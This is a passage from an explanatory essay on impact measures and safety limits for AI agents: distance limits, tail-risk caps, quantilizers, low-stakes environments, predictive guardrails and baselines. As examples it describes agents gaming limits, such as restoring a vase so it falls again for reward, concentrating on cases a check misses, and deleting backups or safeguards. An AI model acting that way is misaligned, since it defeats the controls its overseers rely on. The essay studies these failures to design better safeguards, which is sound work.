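where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ × Δ. After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where η is a step size and α is the rate of violations the designer will accept. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady at one violation in ten steps.

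In a text adventure game where players can lie, steal and betray, an agent without the penalty committed violations in 21.5% of steps. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the agent scored about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score fell by about a quarter. A test with an agent instructed to sabotage code showed a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness.

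Overman and Bayati note that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more conservative only after something goes wrong, so the billion-dollar loss might have to happen once before the method began to prevent such losses.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also measures how much control agents have over their surroundings without specifying any goal, though it does so to evaluate their ability. Krakovna and colleagues had already warned that a penalty on lost control would miss some damage, because an agent that destroyed one object and replaced it with another could have as much control as before.

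### Distances that count what is at stake

KL divergence ignores what an action does. If the starting probabilities are the same, shifting 1% of probability to a harmless synonym adds as much divergence as shifting it to a catastrophic action. Wasserstein distance also counts how different the outcomes are. To turn one distribution into the other, probability has to be moved between outcomes, and each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the old outcome and the new one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any way of moving the probability can achieve.

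Suppose that distance between outcomes means the difference in dollars. The table shows how this measure treats three agents from earlier examples.

| Agent | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a one-in-a-million $1 billion loss | 0.08 nats | $10 million |
| Takes the losing side of a $1 billion bet 51% of the time | 0.0002 nats | $20 million |
| Power-law losses, with those above $1 billion made likelier | 0.00015 nats | $20,000 |

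In each case, the Wasserstein distance equals the increase in expected loss. In general, expected loss cannot rise by more than this distance, even if losses are unbounded. Limiting the distance to $100,000 would keep the chance of the billion-dollar loss to about 0.01%, as would capping the density ratio at 100.

Wasserstein distance is difficult to use because someone has to define how far apart two outcomes are. If a designer counted differences in characters, a program with "<=" would be one character from the same program with "<". An agent that always made this mistake would have a distance of at most 1, even if the reference almost never made it. KL divergence would be 9.2 nats, making it the better safeguard. Wasserstein distance helps against small actions with large effects only when it compares the effects, which requires predicting them. Turner and colleagues could use it to score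 side effects in SafeLife because they could work out how the green cells would have developed without the agent.

A tail-risk limit can cap conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 0.1%. For the reference with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion, that average is $1 million. For the agent with a 1% chance, it is the full $1 billion. A limit of $10 million would keep the chance of that loss to at most one in 100,000. Steady profits can't make up for a rare disaster under a tail-risk limit, as they can under a limit on average results.

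Under a density-ratio cap of 100, an agent's expected loss can't exceed the reference's average loss in its worst 1% of episodes, which is a measure of tail risk. For the billion-dollar action, that average is $100,000, which matches the quantilizer's guarantee. A designer with good records of those episodes could therefore state a distance limit in dollars without predicting what each action leads to. But a short record would probably miss a one-in-a-million loss and greatly underestimate this average.

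### Changing the environment instead of the agent

Under Christiano's low-stakes condition (2021), no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can let an agent make mistakes and correct it afterward. For example, if a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and developers notice and fix the problem within 100 bad decisions, the total loss is at most $100,000, however far the agent is from any reference and whatever it is trying to do.

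Deletion delays, separate test databases and exposure limits all bring an environment closer to this condition. But the calculation depends on capping the harm from each decision and noticing mistakes in time. Debian's weak keys went unnoticed for almost two years, and people might never notice an assistant that shifts votes by a tenth of a point. Some actions can't be made low-stakes at all. Leaking a file, for example, can't be undone the way deleting one can. The agent must also be unable to remove the safeguards, so deleting backups or shortening a delay remains high-stakes even when everything else is recoverable.

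### Wrong predictions

A limit on consequences needs a model of consequences, and that model may be wrong where errors do the most harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that optimization can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A flawed proxy reward creates the same problem, but here the flaw is in the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 plans would all cause the same harm, but the predictions are off by random errors with a standard deviation of $1 million. If an agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm, the model will have underestimated that plan's harm by about $3.2 million on average.

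*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts an action's consequences before the agent takes it, and reports that it recognized long-term risks better than guardrails that only react. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where such benefits come from. They had a language model predict the effects of each action and block actions that looked unsafe. In office-style computer work, this raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Checking every action used about six times as many tokens in the computer work and three times as many in the household tasks.

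The predictions were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky cases. For example, if 2% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 98% of the time. Several models also detected far fewer risks when they had to predict more than one action ahead. An agent that takes small steps toward a large outcome would be most dangerous in those cases.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions. With one agent, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90 but a completion score of only 14. Part of the guardrail's benefit therefore came from hindering the agent, which didn't require accurate predictions.

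The objection that predictions may be poor is weaker against limits that depend little on prediction, such as position limits and backups. It is strongest when harms appear late or outside any system the designers can measure.

### Butterfly effects

If a butterfly's flapping wings can change next month's weather, every action has an enormous impact, and a strict limit on impact would rule out every action. SafeLife has a small version of this problem, because an agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with the plain penalty on change wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

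AUP avoids much of this because it compares expected values instead of exact states. Suppose a robot's choice to turn left or right decides which of two towns a storm will hit in a month, but nobody can predict which turn sends the storm to which town. Each town then has a 50% chance of being hit whichever way the robot turns. The expected value of any goal that depends on the towns is the same, so the penalty is zero. If the agent could predict the storm's path, the expected values would differ and the penalty would apply.

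The agent's foresight matters here, as it does in steering a chaotic system, but the penalty also depends on whose predictions are used to calculate it. If the designers use their own model, an agent with a better one could choose which town the storm hits while the designers' model still gave each a 50% chance. Using the agent's model would capture the difference, but the designers would then have to trust the agent to report it honestly.

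### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that each obvious choice creates a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | A dish of sushi travels toward a hungry diner | The agent takes the dish away, since eating it is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt | It collects the reward and puts the vase back to fall |
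| The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent drives a car on a winding road | It can spill coffee freely, since doing nothing would crash the car anyway |

The third baseline worked best in the tests, where it avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. It has to include simulations of what happens later, or an agent could put a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when it falls.

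Restoring files raises the same question. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a person change it afterward, then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This fully undid the agent's work but also erased the person's. Merging the changes solved the problem when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide what to do about overlapping edits.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as the baseline for the car, instead of doing nothing, but they found this kind of baseline hard to define for tasks in general. A reference policy could supply one, since it describes what a trusted driver would do next. An impact measure would then penalize an agent for how much more it changes the world than the trusted driver would. Like a distance limit, this measure would not penalize the agent for repeating the reference policy's mistakes.

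### Why not put harm into the reward?

One objection to impact measures is that they are either unnecessary or impossible. Designers can't limit harm without measuring it, and if they could measure it, they could subtract it from the reward, which would then no longer be badly flawed.

But a limit can be much cruder than a goal. To guide an agent well, a reward has to rank outcomes correctly, including the strange ones that hard optimization finds. A cautious limit only has to rule out the disasters, and it can also rule out many harmless outcomes. Knight could have capped its positions without knowing what any stock was worth. A rule against deleting anything that has no copy protects valuable records without anyone having to identify which records are valuable.

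Turner's random goals are the best experimental support for this reply. They contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet preserving the agent's ability to achieve them was enough to prevent the side effects in most of the gridworlds. Turner suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. SafeLife gives weaker support, because the choice of auxiliary goal made a large difference there.

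The reply is weaker when the agent is more capable. A crude limit is a proxy for harm, and an agent that maximizes its reward under the limit will look for gains that the limit doesn't measure. Putting the vase back on the belt is a simple example. Designers can respond with wider limits that are harder to get around, such as a cap on Knight's total positions instead of its net position. But wider limits also forbid more of the agent's useful work, as POLAR's results in retail suggest. The objection doesn't rule out impact measures, but a crude limit may have to be very restrictive to stop an agent that is good at finding loopholes.

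### What each limit has to know

| | Limit on distance | Limit on consequences |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must know | How likely the reference is to act the same way over a whole episode | What actions lead to, and which changes count |
| A harm nobody thought of | Bounded, if the reference rarely causes it | Missed, unless the measure is very general |
| A harm the reference often causes | Allowed | Can be blocked |
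| An ordinary command in the wrong place | Blocked only if the reference would know better | Blocked if the check can see what the command affects |
| Useful work it may prevent | New methods | Large or irreversible improvements |

Limits on occupancy, as in the insulin simulation, fall partway between the two.

Limits on distance and limits on consequences have different enough weaknesses that using both can be much safer than using either alone. In the earlier example, the reference causes a billion-dollar loss once in a million episodes. Suppose a check on consequences harmlessly stops 99% of these cases, which lowers the reference's risk to one in 100 million. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that at most a hundredfold, to one in a million, so its expected loss per episode is at most $1,000, compared with $100,000 without the check.

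The same check helps much less when the agent has a KL limit of 0.08 nats. That agent can shift probability onto the cases the check misses and still cause the loss in about 0.65% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the check. Its expected loss is $6.5 million. A density-ratio cap works well here because it keeps the agent from concentrating on the cases the check misses, which are where an optimizer is most likely to end up.

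Even this combination works only if the reference rarely causes the harm or a check can detect it. Perhaps neither condition held for Debian's deleted line.
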